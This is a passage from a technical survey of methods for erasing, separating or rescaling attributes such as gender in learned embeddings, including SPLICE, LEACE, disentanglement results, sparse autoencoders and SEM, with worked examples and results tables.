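The errors grew as the parity gap shrank. Zhao and Gordon regard this as confirming their theory, but their theorem doesn't explain the increase. The base rates differ by 19.7 points, and the two error rates already added up to 27.5 points without an adversary, so the theorem would have allowed perfect parity with no additional errors. It matters more for classifiers that are already accurate. A weight of 5 reduced the parity gap by more than four fifths and lowered accuracy by 0.9 points, while increasing the weight to 50 lowered accuracy by another 3.5 points and reduced the gap almost no further.

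Some fairness criteria do not conflict with accuracy in this way. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) points out that even when base rates differ, an error-free classifier satisfies *accuracy parity*, which requires equal error rates across groups. Erasure helps with accuracy parity only under further conditions. Zhao and Gordon prove that the difference in error rates between two groups is at most the sum of three quantities: the noise in both groups' labels, the distance between their distributions, and the disagreement between their best decision rules. Erasure reduces only the distance between the distributions, and in the census experiment the difference in error rates hardly changed.

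Like the equal opportunity criterion, these results assume that the recorded labels are correct. If past discrimination shaped the labels, the user of the system may want some of the predictions that count as errors.

### When the attribute nearly determines the label

Li and colleagues prove a bound on how much the edited embedding can reveal about the task label $Y$:

$$I(V;Y)\le I(V;A)+H(Y\mid A)$$

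$H(Y\mid A)$ is the uncertainty about the label that remains for someone who knows the attribute, so it is small when the correlation is strong. The bound follows because $V$ has at least as much information about $Y$ and $A$ together as about $Y$ alone:

$$I(V;Y)\le I(V;Y,A)=I(V;A)+I(V;Y\mid A)\le I(V;A)+H(Y\mid A)$$

For the eight biographies, $H(Y\mid A)$ is 0.81 bits, and the best pairing keeps 0.5 bits of information about profession. If all the men were surgeons and all the women nurses, $H(Y\mid A)$ would be zero, and erasing gender would also erase all information about profession.

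Li and colleagues then tested how existing methods perform as the correlation grows. They used Colored MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in which each digit has its own colour, with some random variation, in the training images and a random colour in the test images. Earlier studies had used colour variances between 0.02 and 0.05, but they tried smaller ones, which make colour a better predictor of the digit. Every method they tested had a breaking point, beyond which its accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of an ordinary classifier.

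The same thing happened with photographs. The most extreme test used CelebA's training set without blond men or women who weren't blond, which left 89,754 images in which sex determined hair colour. An ordinary network trained on these images classified hair colour correctly in 33.9% of the test images that went against the pattern. The six methods designed to remove the bias scored between 29.1% and 33.9%, and reduced the estimated information about sex in the embeddings by at most 3.5%. On census data with an equally extreme correlation, no method exceeded 1.5% accuracy on the people who went against the pattern.

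The theorem shows that these methods could not have both removed the attribute and kept the task. In practice, they kept the attribute. Li and colleagues think this is because the training losses give more weight to accuracy than to removal.

But the bound does not prove that a network has to rely on the shortcut. When colour has no random variation, the shape of a digit determines its colour in the training data, so a probe could predict colour from the embeddings of a network that used only shape. Such a network would do well on the test images, yet a method that requires independence on the training data has to reject it. A method that only measures whether the embeddings contain colour information can't distinguish this network from one that uses colour.

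Data with a weaker correlation would loosen the bound, and Li and colleagues suggest using additional unlabelled data to do this. *SABAF* (2023) restates the bound and proposes an adversarial filtering method for strongly correlated data.

### Hiding the attribute from linear classifiers while keeping the task

Linear guardedness requires much less than independence, and it can leave the task intact even when the base rates differ. Suppose the embeddings of the eight biographies are single numbers:

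| | Surgeons | Nurses |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.25 (three people) | −0.75 (one person) |
| Women | 0.75 (one person) | −0.25 (three people) |

The values for men and for women both average zero, so the embedding linearly guards gender. Yet the rule "positive means surgeon" classifies all eight people correctly. The rule labels 75% of the men and 25% of the women as surgeons, which violates demographic parity, so the result is consistent with Zhao and Gordon. A nonlinear classifier can also determine everyone's gender, since each of the four values belongs to only one gender.

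Several linear methods use this freedom to try to protect the task. *OSCaR* (2020) keeps both the attribute and the task in the embedding and changes the angle between them. In an example from *VERB* (2021), the gender direction comes from words such as "he" and "woman", and the occupation direction from words such as "engineer" and "nurse". OSCaR rotates the occupation direction, within the plane containing both, until it is perpendicular to the gender direction. It rotates other words in the plane by smaller amounts, so that the edit varies smoothly, and leaves everything outside the plane unchanged. *VERB* notes that some associations can remain. Holstege and colleagues list OSCaR among the methods that give up linear guardedness to retain information about the task.

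Their own method, SPLICE, keeps the guarantee. It looks for a matrix $P$ that changes the centred embeddings as little as possible on average, subject to two constraints:

$$P\,\Sigma_{XA}=0\qquad\text{and}\qquad P\,\Sigma_{XY}=\Sigma_{XY}$$

$\Sigma_{XA}$ is the embedding's covariance with the attribute, and $\Sigma_{XY}$ is its covariance with the task label. The first constraint is the condition for linear guardedness, which LEACE also satisfies. The second requires the edit to leave the covariance with the task label exactly as it was. Holstege and colleagues prove that the best such edit is

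$$P=W^{+}R\,(U^{\top}R)^{-1}U^{\top}W$$

The matrix $W$ whitens the embeddings, as in LEACE. The columns of $U$ form an orthonormal basis for all directions orthogonal to the whitened attribute covariance $W\Sigma_{XA}$. The columns of $R$ form an orthonormal basis for the space spanned by the whitened task covariance $W\Sigma_{XY}$ and all directions orthogonal to both covariances.

From right to left, the formula whitens the embedding and computes its coordinates along $U$, which discards the attribute direction. It then finds the only combination of the columns of $R$ with the same coordinates along $U$, and undoes the whitening. Setting $R=U$ gives LEACE, so SPLICE and LEACE agree if the whitened covariances with attribute and task are orthogonal. If the whitened covariances share a direction, as when the label is the same as the attribute, the two constraints contradict each other and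 SPLICE has no solution.

In the two-dimensional example used for LEACE, each coordinate has variance 2, the two coordinates have covariance 1, and their covariance with the attribute is (1, 0). Suppose their covariance with the task label is (1, 1). SPLICE must map the attribute covariance (1, 0) to zero and leave the task covariance (1, 1) unchanged, so it must map (0, 1) to (1, 1). The only edit that does this replaces $(x_1,x_2)$ with $(x_2,x_2)$. The mean squared change is the variance of $x_1-x_2$, which is $2+2-2=2$.

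| Edit | $(x_1,x_2)$ becomes | Covariance with task label | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal projection (SAL) | $(0,\,x_2)$ | (0, 1) | 2 |
| LEACE | $(x_2/2,\,x_2)$ | (0.5, 1) | 1.5 |
| SPLICE | $(x_2,\,x_2)$ | (1, 1) | 2 |

SPLICE preserves the covariance by copying $x_2$ into the first coordinate. Suppose a frozen classifier's score is the sum of the two coordinates. The score's covariance with the task label is 2 before the edit, 1 after the orthogonal projection and 1.5 after LEACE. It stays at 2 after SPLICE because the sum now includes $x_2$ twice.

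The copying becomes extreme when the task covariance points in almost the same direction as the attribute covariance. If the task covariance were (1, 0.1), SPLICE would send $(x_1,x_2)$ to $(10x_2,\,x_2)$, and the mean squared change would be 182.

### Why retraining removes the difference

All three edits in the table remove the same direction, so Holstege and colleagues' theorem about retrained classifiers covers SPLICE as well as LEACE and SAL. A classifier retrained without a penalty on large weights makes the same predictions whichever edit is used.

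The proof shows that an invertible linear map converts the output of one projection into the output of the other. The map exists because two embeddings with the same output under one projection differ only along the removed directions, so they also have the same output under the other. Any classifier weights for one output can therefore be converted into weights for the other that give every input the same score, so the best scores the two classifiers can achieve are the same. For example, a weight of 1 on $x_2$ after the orthogonal projection gives the same score as weights of (0.5, 0.5) after SPLICE.

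The equivalence no longer holds if the classifier is trained with a penalty on large weights. To produce the score $x_2$, the classifier needs weights whose squares add up to 1 after the orthogonal projection, 0.8 after LEACE and 0.5 after SPLICE. The penalty for using the surviving task information is therefore smallest after SPLICE.

Holstege and colleagues tested this on biographies, where the task was to classify whether someone was a professor. They created training sets in which being a professor and being male agreed in 50% to 90% of cases, and a test set in which the two were uncorrelated. At 90%, LEACE preserved only 7% of the squared length of the task covariance, and SAL preserved 0.1%. As the correlation grew, penalised classifiers trained after SPLICE had higher accuracy and worst-group accuracy than those trained after LEACE or SAL. When they weakened the penalty, the differences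 disappeared, as the theorem predicts.

On the full set of biographies, with all 28 professions, SPLICE had no clear advantage over LEACE even when the classifier was frozen. Accuracy was 81.1% with both, and the true-positive-rate gap fell from 14.2 points to 12.4 with SPLICE and 12.1 with LEACE. So SPLICE's advantage in classification seems limited to correlations stronger than those in this dataset.

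### Separating stereotype from factual gender

Language models are a more natural use for SPLICE, because retraining their last layer is usually impractical. Holstege and colleagues gave three Llama models openings such as "The plumber wanted that" and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word. Each profession has a stereotype score and a factual score. "Plumber" has a high stereotype score, while "waiter" has a high factual score and "waitress" a low one, because those words indicate gender. They aimed to remove the stereotype and keep the factual information.

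They used 219 professions to calculate the edits and 101 others to test them, choosing the test sentences so that the two scores were uncorrelated. A regression estimated how the odds of "he" against "she" depended on each score. An effect of 3 means the odds triple when the score rises by one unit, and an effect of 1 means the score makes no difference.

| Model | Effect | Unedited | SAL | LEACE | SPLICE |
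|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Stereotype | 3.59 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| | Factual | 15.71 | 5.90 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | Stereotype | 3.84 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| | Factual | 20.20 | 4.81 | 16.32 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | Stereotype | 3.98 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| | Factual | 19.02 | 3.50 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

All three edits removed most of the stereotype effect and slightly reversed it. The value of 0.79 means that a more male-stereotyped profession makes "he" a little less likely.

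The factual effect is harder to judge. Holstege and colleagues say SPLICE "increased or preserved" it, although it fell in Llama 3 8B. If preserving the effect means keeping it close to its original size, LEACE did better on both Llama 2 models. In the 7B model, SPLICE multiplied the effect by 1.54, while LEACE divided it by 1.29. SPLICE kept it closer to the original only in Llama 3 8B, where SPLICE divided it by 1.42 and LEACE by 2.48.

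The two-dimensional example suggests why the effect can rise. SPLICE preserves a covariance, and when part of that covariance lies in the directions it must remove, it compensates by enlarging what is left. Holstege and colleagues made this visible by removing smiling from the pixels of CelebA images while preserving whether the person wore glasses, in a sample where the two attributes agreed 90% of the time. SPLICE tended to darken the area around the eyes of people with glasses and lighten it for people without them.

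Whether a rise in the factual effect is a problem depends on the purpose. A writing assistant that becomes more certain that a waitress is "she" probably does no harm. But in an experiment on how much a model relies on stereotypes, a stronger factual effect is an unwanted side effect, as a weaker one would be. The increase can also be large. When Holstege and colleagues edited the last nine layers of Llama 2 7B, SPLICE raised the factual effect to 78.17, five times its original value, compared with 26.12 for LEACE.

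Editing the last layer with SPLICE improved accuracy on the pronoun sentences of WinoBias more than the other edits did in two of the three models tested, especially on sentences that went against the stereotype. But in Llama 2 7B, editing more layers made the results worse, possibly because the edit had to preserve covariances with 40 professions at once.

Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theory of when preserving the task covariance should work better than LEACE, and that prioritizing this preservation over keeping the edit small can distort the embeddings, particularly in middle layers. SPLICE also needs labels for whatever it preserves. This suits a classifier with one known task, but Avitan and colleagues point out that the other information an edit might damage is usually unknown.

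## Giving each kind of information its own coordinates

Unlike erasure, which removes an attribute from an embedding, *disentanglement* keeps the attribute but confines it to its own coordinates, so that the user can decide later whether to include it. For example, a hospital could use the age coordinates when clinical thresholds depend on age, and set them to a constant otherwise. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, point out that researchers have no agreed formal definition of disentanglement. The usual idea is that a change in one underlying factor of the data should change only one part of the embedding.

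Two kinds of information can have separate coordinates and still be correlated. If an embedding of biographies had one block of coordinates for gender and another for profession, deleting the gender block would still leave whatever can be inferred about gender from profession. Disentanglement therefore gives a weaker guarantee than complete erasure, but it keeps task information that complete erasure would remove.

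### What unlabelled data cannot settle

Locatello and colleagues prove that a network cannot learn to separate the factors from unlabelled data without assumptions about both the model and the data.

A simple case shows why. Suppose two independent factors, the size $s$ and the colour $c$ of an object, determine an image, and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Now define

$$u=\frac{s+c}{\sqrt2},\qquad v=\frac{s-c}{\sqrt2}$$

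These two quantities are also independent and follow the same bell curves, and $s$ and $c$ can be recovered from them. So for any process that generates images from $s$ and $c$, there is another that generates the same images, with the same frequencies, from $u$ and $v$. A method given only the images therefore cannot determine which pair is the real one, even though a change in size alone changes both $u$ and $v$.

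The theorem extends this to any set of independent factors with a probability density. Infinitely many other sets have the same distribution and mix all the original factors. One way to build such a set is to transform each factor so that it follows a bell curve, rotate as above, and reverse the transformation.

Real data may still have structure that a method can exploit, so Locatello and colleagues tested how well existing methods worked in practice. They trained each of six methods at six settings, with 50 random seeds, on seven sets of simple images whose true factors were known, for a total of 12,600 networks. All six were variants of the *variational autoencoder*, in which an encoder compresses an image into a few noisy numbers (here ten), a decoder rebuilds the image from them, and a penalty pushes the numbers towards a simple distribution.

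The random seed and the strength of the penalty mattered more than the choice of method. Locatello and colleagues also found no way to pick out the well-disentangled networks without labels, even by reusing settings that had worked on another dataset. Most methods made the noisy numbers uncorrelated, but the noise-free averages, which people use as the embedding, generally stayed correlated. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer account of this work, adds that different measures of disentanglement do not always agree.

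### Whether separation makes predictions fairer

Locatello, Abbati and colleagues (2019), in *On the Fairness of Disentangled Representations*, reused the 12,600 networks to study fairness. For each network, they took every pair of factors, treated one as the task label and the other as the sensitive attribute, and trained a classifier on 10,000 labelled embeddings. Neither the network nor the classifier saw the sensitive attribute. They then measured how far the classifier's predictions $\hat y$ departed from demographic parity:

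$$\text{unfairness}=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s}\mathrm{TV}\big(p(\hat y),\,p(\hat y\mid s)\big)$$

Here $|S|$ is the number of attribute values, and TV (total variation) is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If a classifier labels 50% of all images "square", but 65% of the red ones and 35% of the blue ones, its unfairness is 15%.

The task label and the attribute were independent in the data, so a perfect classifier would have had zero unfairness. But unfairness reached 15% to 25% on five of the seven datasets. Higher scores on five of the six disentanglement measures were consistently correlated with lower unfairness.

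More disentangled embeddings also gave more accurate classifiers, which could explain the correlation between disentanglement and fairness. To check this, Locatello and colleagues compared each network with the five closest to it in accuracy. The correlation weakened, and disappeared for some measures on two datasets, but mostly remained. In a related test, the most accurate classifier was fairer than a randomly chosen one 84.2% of the time.

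They also prove that the best possible predictions can be unfair even when the attribute and the label are independent. Suppose a set of photographs shows equal numbers of men and women, and half of each group are surgeons, but a badge is visible only on the male surgeons. Everyone with a badge is a surgeon, and so is one in three of the people without one. The best probability estimates are therefore 1 for people with a badge and 1/3 for everyone else, which average 2/3 for men and 1/3 for women. Disentanglement can't fix this, because the photographs don't show which women are surgeons.

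The study is encouraging, but its design leaves out the main difficulty with real data. When gender and profession are independent, a separate gender block does not help a classifier predict profession. In the biographies it would help, so a classifier trained on the profession labels would use the block unless someone deleted it. The study's correlations also come from one collection of networks, and Locatello and colleagues warn that another collection might give different ones.

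### Separation with supervision

*Neutralizing Gender Bias in Word Embeddings with Latent Disentanglement and Counterfactual Generation* (Shin, Song and colleagues, 2020) uses labels to split word embeddings into a semantic part and a gender part. Its network is a *siamese* autoencoder, in which two copies with the same weights process two words side by side. The network also has a *gradient reversal layer*, which leaves its input unchanged but flips the sign of the training signal passed back through it. A single training step can therefore improve a gender classifier while making the encoder's output harder for that classifier to use.

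The method converts the gender information in each word's embedding to generate a counterfactual version, rather than simply deleting that information. It then combines the original and counterfactual versions into a neutral embedding. Shin and colleagues report less bias than with earlier methods and little loss of meaning. However, gradient reversal is a form of adversarial training, so a new probe may still detect gender information that the training classifier missed, as happened in Elazar and Goldberg's experiment.

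Supervision need not take the form of attribute labels. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *A Multi-Task Approach for Disentangling Syntax and Semantics in Sentence Representations*, used half a million pairs of paraphrases, on the assumption that two paraphrases share their meaning and differ only in syntax. Their variational autoencoder gives each sentence 50 numbers for semantics and 50 for syntax. They added three training losses:

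- **Swapping.** The decoder has to rebuild one paraphrase from its own syntactic part and the other paraphrase's semantic part.
- **Matching.** The semantic parts of two paraphrases must be closer to each other than to those of other sentences.
- **Word order.** A small network has to predict each word's position from the syntactic part and the word's embedding.

They then used each part alone to judge how similar two sentences are in meaning, and correlated the results with reference scores:

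| Training | Semantic part | Syntactic part |
|---|---|---|
| No extra losses | 45.5% | 40.8% |
| Word order only | 51.5% | 28.1% |
| All three losses | 72.3% | 20.1% |
| All three, with recurrent networks | 72.9% | 11.3% |

The two parts carried almost the same information without the extra losses, as the impossibility theorem suggests, but clearly specialised once the losses were added. Separation did not reduce accuracy here, although the best result was only one point above the 71.9% that Chen and colleagues got from simply averaging word embeddings trained on paraphrases. The syntactic part may still encode meaning despite its low scores in the last column, because the test uses cosine similarity, and Sun and colleagues found that a linear probe can detect information that cosine similarity misses. Chen and colleagues do not claim that syntax and semantics can be fully separated.

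A frozen model's embeddings may already hold some kinds of information in separate coordinates. In *Tracking linguistic information in transformer-based sentence embeddings through targeted sparsification*, Nastase and Merlo (2024) looked for grammatical information in sentence embeddings from the language model Electra. They built artificial sentences from noun, prepositional and verb phrases in 14 patterns. Given one sentence, their system had to choose the one with the same pattern from seven others.

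The system arranges the 768 numbers of an embedding in a grid of 32 rows and 24 columns and scans separate regions of it with 40 pattern detectors. This produces 240 signals, which the system compresses into five numbers. Normally every signal can influence all five. Nastase and Merlo "sparsified" the system by allowing each signal to influence only one, and the F1 score fell only from 0.997 to 0.977. They could then trace each of the five numbers back to particular regions. Of the 240 signals, 83 did not distinguish between the patterns. The largest differences came from the bottom of the grid, many of them from the last two rows, which hold 48 of the 768 numbers.

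They conclude that specific regions encode this information. Their experiment shows that the information is easy to find there, but it may also be elsewhere, because they did not delete those regions and probe what was left. SFID, a coordinate edit, illustrates this risk because it left gender almost fully readable.

### Sparse autoencoders

Instead of looking for an attribute among the existing coordinates, a sparse autoencoder rewrites the embedding as a few active features from a large learned dictionary. Shin and Kim (2026), in *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one on 3.8 million sentences from Wikipedia. It turns the 1,024 numbers produced by the embedding model E5 into 12,288 features and keeps 32 of them. With $x$ as the embedding and $b$ as a learned offset, the computation is

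$$h=\mathrm{TopK}\big(W_e(x-b)\big),\qquad \hat x=W_d\,h+b$$

1. The encoder $W_e$ gives every feature a score.
2. Top-k selection keeps the $k$ highest scores and sets the rest to zero. An older approach penalises large scores instead, but this makes the active features weaker than they should be.
3. The decoder $W_d$ has one direction for each feature. It multiplies each direction by the feature's score and adds up the results to rebuild the embedding.

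Training adjusts the weights to make $\hat x$ as close to $x$ as possible. To edit an embedding, one sets a feature to zero or multiplies it by some factor before the last step.

Suppose the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0, 0) for medicine, (0, 1, 0) for female and (0, 0, 1) for sport, with $b=0$ and $k=2$. If the encoder's scores are dot products, the embedding (3, 2, 0.5) gets scores of 3, 2 and 0.5. The autoencoder keeps medicine and female and rebuilds the embedding as (3, 2, 0). Deleting the female feature gives (3, 0, 0), and halving it gives (3, 1, 0).

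This method needs no labels, so by the impossibility theorem it must rely on an assumption, here that each input involves only a few features, which add up linearly. This assumption can favour size and colour over their mixtures if most images differ from the average in only one factor. For example, an image with $s=2$ and $c=0$ needs one active feature in the original coordinates but two in the rotated ones, where $u=v\approx1.41$. Whether the assumption fits gender or race is an empirical question.

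People have to name the features afterwards. Shin and Kim gave a language model the ten sentences that activated a feature most strongly and asked what the sentences had in common. Many features had a clear subject, such as reviews of films and music, but others did not. One responded to "Ajax" as a football club, a warship and a Greek hero.

The rebuilt embedding also differs from the original even when nobody edits it. In the example above, the sport score of 0.5 disappeared. Shin and Kim's autoencoder lost 7.4% of the variance in the embeddings. The lost part can be added back after an edit, but this also restores any information about the attribute in that part.

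A large dictionary creates another problem, *feature splitting*, in which several narrow features replace a general one. Suppose the dictionary above also had a feature for women's football, in the direction (0, 0.6, 0.8). This feature alone, with a score of 2.5, could represent the embedding (0, 1.5, 2), leaving the female feature at zero. Deleting the female feature would then change nothing, although the embedding still contains 1.5 units of the female direction.

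### Deleting features to remove an attribute

In an early and influential application to bias, Marks, Rager and colleagues (*Sparse Feature Circuits*, 2024) trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses using biographies in which all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. They inspected the sparse features that influenced its decisions and deleted those that looked relevant to gender but not to profession. The edited classifier relied much less on gender when tested on balanced biographies. This approach works without examples that break the correlation between gender and profession, but a person has to judge the features.

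Later work has automated more of the process. An, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness*, train autoencoders on face photographs or captions without attribute labels, find the features that respond most to particular demographic groups, and deactivate them. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, instead keep only the features they want. They describe documents by 65,536 features and, to sort them by tone, for example, keep only the features whose labels concern tone. This method matched or outperformed ordinary embeddings at retrieving texts with a given property.

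Standardised tests suggest that one attribute can involve very many features. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, used a test from the benchmark suite SAEBench that involves changing which country the language model Gemma-2-2B assigns to a city without changing its answers about the city's language or continent. An automatic search selected the features needed for this from three autoencoders with about 65,000 features each. It chose 12,900 from one, 2,828 from another and 3,654 from the third. These numbers probably overstate the spread, since between 40% and 59% of the selected features were active in fewer than eight of the test contexts, but excluding these still left more than a thousand features from each autoencoder.

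Hoang and colleagues then deleted features one at a time and compared the model's output with its output for the unedited reconstruction, so that reconstruction error would not count as an effect of the feature. Few features changed the output in the same direction across contexts. Features for facts such as countries had more regular effects than features for operations such as copying, but even their effects usually spanned several directions.

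This inconsistency arises in the layers that process the edited embedding. It matters less for a linear classifier applied directly to the rebuilt embedding. Deleting feature $j$ then changes the score by $-h_j\,(w\cdot d_j)$, where $w$ is the classifier's weight vector and $d_j$ is the feature's direction. Since $h_j$ is never negative, the change always has the same sign.

Hoang and colleagues also cite two findings that raise doubts about the learned dictionaries. Korznikov and colleagues (2026) found that autoencoders with frozen random encoders and decoders did about as well as fully trained ones on some tests of editing and probing. Wu and colleagues (2025) found that simpler methods often controlled a model's behaviour better than sparse features did.

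### Sparse Embedding Modulation

*SEM* (Guimard, Bartsch and colleagues, 2026) applies sparse autoencoders to CLIP, which can classify a photograph without further training by comparing it with captions such as "a photo of a landbird". Its method, Sparse Embedding Modulation, edits only the captions' embeddings, using a "Matryoshka" autoencoder that learns to rebuild an embedding at several levels of detail. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) developed this design for CLIP in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* and reported a cosine similarity of 0.99 between original and rebuilt embeddings. SEM's version has 16,384 features and was trained on 8.5 million captions.

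To test whether these features separate gender from profession, Guimard and colleagues wrote captions for every combination of 100 professions and two genders. They trained a linear probe to predict profession, then a second probe to predict gender from the first probe's scores alone. The second probe was 92.3% accurate with CLIP's own embeddings and 80.0% accurate with the sparse features. Guessing would give 50%, so the sparse features separated gender from profession better than CLIP's embeddings did, but far from completely. The sparse version has many more coordinates than CLIP, so an equally large set of random features would have been a useful control.

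The simplest variant, SEMi, needs no description of the bias. It works in four steps:

1. A language model writes ten paraphrases of the caption, and SEMi takes each feature's median activation over them.
2. It compares this value with the feature's activation on 328 neutral captions about varied subjects. The feature's content score $S_c$ is the share of neutral captions on which it is less active.
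3. It keeps a fraction $M=S_c^2$ of the activation and fills the rest with the feature's median $m$ over the neutral captions, giving $Mh+(1-M)m$.
4. The decoder turns the modified features back into an embedding.

Suppose the caption "a photo of a landbird" activates a bird feature more strongly than 98% of the neutral captions do, and a forest feature more strongly than 60% do. SEMi keeps 96% of the bird feature but only 36% of the forest feature. This assumes that any feature not distinctive of the caption is probably spurious. Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* that SEMi still depends on text, even though nobody has to name the bias.

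If the user does name the bias, the variant SEMb also calculates a bias score $S_b$ from captions such as "a portrait of a man". The score is high if a feature is more active for one group than on both the neutral captions and the captions for other groups. SEMb then uses

$$M=(1+S_c-S_b)^2$$

This weakens features whose bias score exceeds their content score and strengthens the others. A feature with $S_c=0.3$ and $S_b=0.9$ keeps 16% of its activation, while one with $S_c=0.95$ and $S_b=0.15$ has its activation multiplied by $M=3.24$. SEMbi combines this formula with the paraphrases.

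The table shows worst-group accuracy on blond hair in CelebA and on the bird photographs described earlier, for a smaller and a larger version of CLIP. The projection removes a bias direction calculated from captions. PRISM uses text written by a language model to learn a separate linear projection for every task and bias.

| Method | Hair, smaller | Hair, larger | Birds, smaller | Birds, larger |
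|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited CLIP | 61.2% | 78.0% | 25.0% | 39.6% |
| Projection | 60.9% | 78.5% | 28.8% | 47.7% |
| SEMi | 61.0% | 74.4% | 49.6% | 52.3% |
| SEMb | 70.9% | 82.4% | 43.0% | 63.1% |
| SEMbi | 71.8% | 82.0% | 54.5% | 68.4% |
| PRISM | 67.9% | 83.5% | 60.3% | 65.7% |

SEMi greatly improved the results for birds without being given a description of the bias, but it did not help with hair. This may be because all paraphrases of captions about blond hair strongly evoke women, so SEMi treats the female features as content. That can't be the whole explanation, since "landbird" should evoke land in the same way.

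The comparison with linear methods also favors SEMbi less than Guimard and colleagues suggest. SEMbi clearly beat the simple projection, but PRISM did about as well as SEMbi on worst-group accuracy and much better on overall accuracy for the bird dataset (88.6% and 91.8%, compared with SEMbi's 80.7% and 83.5%). PRISM's disadvantage is that it must be retrained for each new task and bias.

*SEM* also tests a version without the autoencoder, which takes the median of the paraphrases' ordinary CLIP embeddings. On birds with the smaller CLIP, its worst-group accuracy was 56.3%, compared with 49.8% for SEMi in the same experiment. But with the larger CLIP, it was well behind SEMi on both tasks. Another version weakened biased features without strengthening content. On birds with the smaller CLIP, its worst-group accuracy was only 8.1%, compared with 43.3% for the full SEMb, though it did slightly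 better than SEMb on hair. Much of the improvement on birds therefore came from amplifying the wanted information.

Results for image search were also mixed. For stereotyped queries such as "a photo of a criminal", Guimard and colleagues measured how far the gender mix of the top 500 faces was from balanced retrieval, with zero as the ideal. On the FairFace photographs, the projection reduced the imbalance from 0.114 to 0.034 with the larger CLIP but increased it from 0.139 to 0.335 with the smaller one. SEMb was more consistent, reducing it to 0.097 with both models, though the projection did better with the larger one.

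### Dictionaries made of words

A learned feature has no meaning until someone names it. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, avoid this step by building the dictionary from the CLIP embeddings of words. SpLiCE (which is unrelated to the projection SPLICE) needs no training and expresses an embedding as a sum of a few words' embeddings with positive weights. *What Does Prompt Learning Change?* (2026) uses such a dictionary to describe how CLIP's text embeddings change when people adapt its prompts.

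However, a word's weight is an unreliable guide to whether a picture shows what the word names. *ConceptBasis* (Zhou and Gerych, 2026) tested 174 of the words on 3,982 photographs. On average, a word had zero weight in 92.7% of the photographs that showed its concept, and 41 of the words had zero weight in all such photographs. The weights scored 0.536 at identifying which photographs showed a concept, where 0.5 is guessing, while the difference between group averages scored 0.907. SpLiCE can represent a picture of a tiger using the word "tiger" and leave "animal" at zero, so deleting the "animal" component would not change that representation. Similarly, deleting "woman" may miss gender information assigned to other words.

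Zhou and Gerych instead learn the directions from labels. A language model labels every photograph for 256 concepts, and a single regression on all the labels estimates how much each concept changes the embedding when the others stay the same. They also train small networks on top of the frozen model to bring these directions closer to perpendicular. To test the directions, they added up those for ten attributes of a photograph and used the sum to search 278 photographs. The right photograph was among the top five results in 72.8% of cases, compared with 62.0% when they trained with differences between group averages instead. Performance on ordinary retrieval between images and captions hardly changed.

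The invented biographies used earlier to test INLP illustrate what the regression does. When three quarters of the men were surgeons and three quarters of the women were nurses, the difference between the group averages mixed gender with profession. But a man and a woman in the same profession always differ by (0, 4). For example, the male surgeon is at (1, 1) and the female surgeon is at (1, −3). Regression on gender and profession together recovers this difference. Projecting it out removes the second coordinate and leaves the first, which separates surgeons from nurses perfectly. A probe can still predict gender from profession with 75% accuracy.

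## Strengthening or changing a component instead of deleting it

Projecting out a direction deletes it, while SEMb could also multiply a feature by more than 1. One formula covers both kinds of edit. Centre the embeddings so that their average is zero, and let $P$ be the orthogonal projection that keeps only the component of interest, such as language. (In earlier formulas, $P$ stood for the edit that removes a component.) The edited embedding is

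$$x' = x + (a-1)\,Px$$

Setting $a=0$ deletes the component, and $a=1$ leaves it unchanged. Values between 0 and 1 weaken it, values above 1 amplify it, and negative values reverse it.

*Toward Fine-Grained Forgetting* (2026) uses partial weakening to suppress an attribute in a language model that also processes images. It multiplies the attribute's component by a small number $\epsilon$ and everything else by $1+\epsilon$. Apart from the overall factor $1+\epsilon$, this is the formula above with $a=\epsilon/(1+\epsilon)$, which is about 0.09 when $\epsilon=0.1$.

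A variant sets the component to the same value $c$ for every input:

$$x' = x - Px + c$$

Deleting a component is the special case $c=0$ of setting it to a constant $c$. If the embeddings haven't been centred, zero may be far from any value the network normally produces. SPD, the method of Zhao and colleagues, avoids this problem by using a neutral average as the constant.

### What rescaling changes

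Suppose embeddings have one coordinate for topic and one for language. Documents A and B cover the same topic in different languages, and C covers a different topic in the same language as A.

| Edit | A | B | C | Cosine similarity of A and B | Of A and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| Double topic | (2, 1) | (2, −1) | (−2, 1) | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| Halve language | (1, 0.5) | (1, −0.5) | (−1, 0.5) | 0.6 | −0.6 |
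| Delete language | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | 1 | −1 |
| Set language to 1 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) | 1 | 0 |

Before the edit, a search engine that started from A could not tell which of the other two documents was on the same topic. Doubling topic and halving language both fix this, and they give the same similarities because the resulting vectors differ only by a factor of 2, which cosine similarity ignores. In general,

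$$x+(a-1)Px = a\left[Px+\tfrac1a\,(x-Px)\right]$$

so amplifying one component by $a$ has the same effect on cosine similarity as dividing everything else by $a$. In the example, the similarity of A and B becomes $(a^2-1)/(a^2+1)$, which is 0.8 for $a=3$ and 0.98 for $a=10$. Strong amplification therefore approaches deletion of everything else. It doesn't require anyone to identify the unwanted information, but it also weakens information that might have been useful.

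The most extreme way to strengthen a component is to keep only that component. *Controlling Embedding Spaces with Text-Conditioned Transformations* (2026) uses this as a simple baseline for emphasising an attribute in CLIP's image embeddings, by projecting them onto the directions of the attribute's labels.

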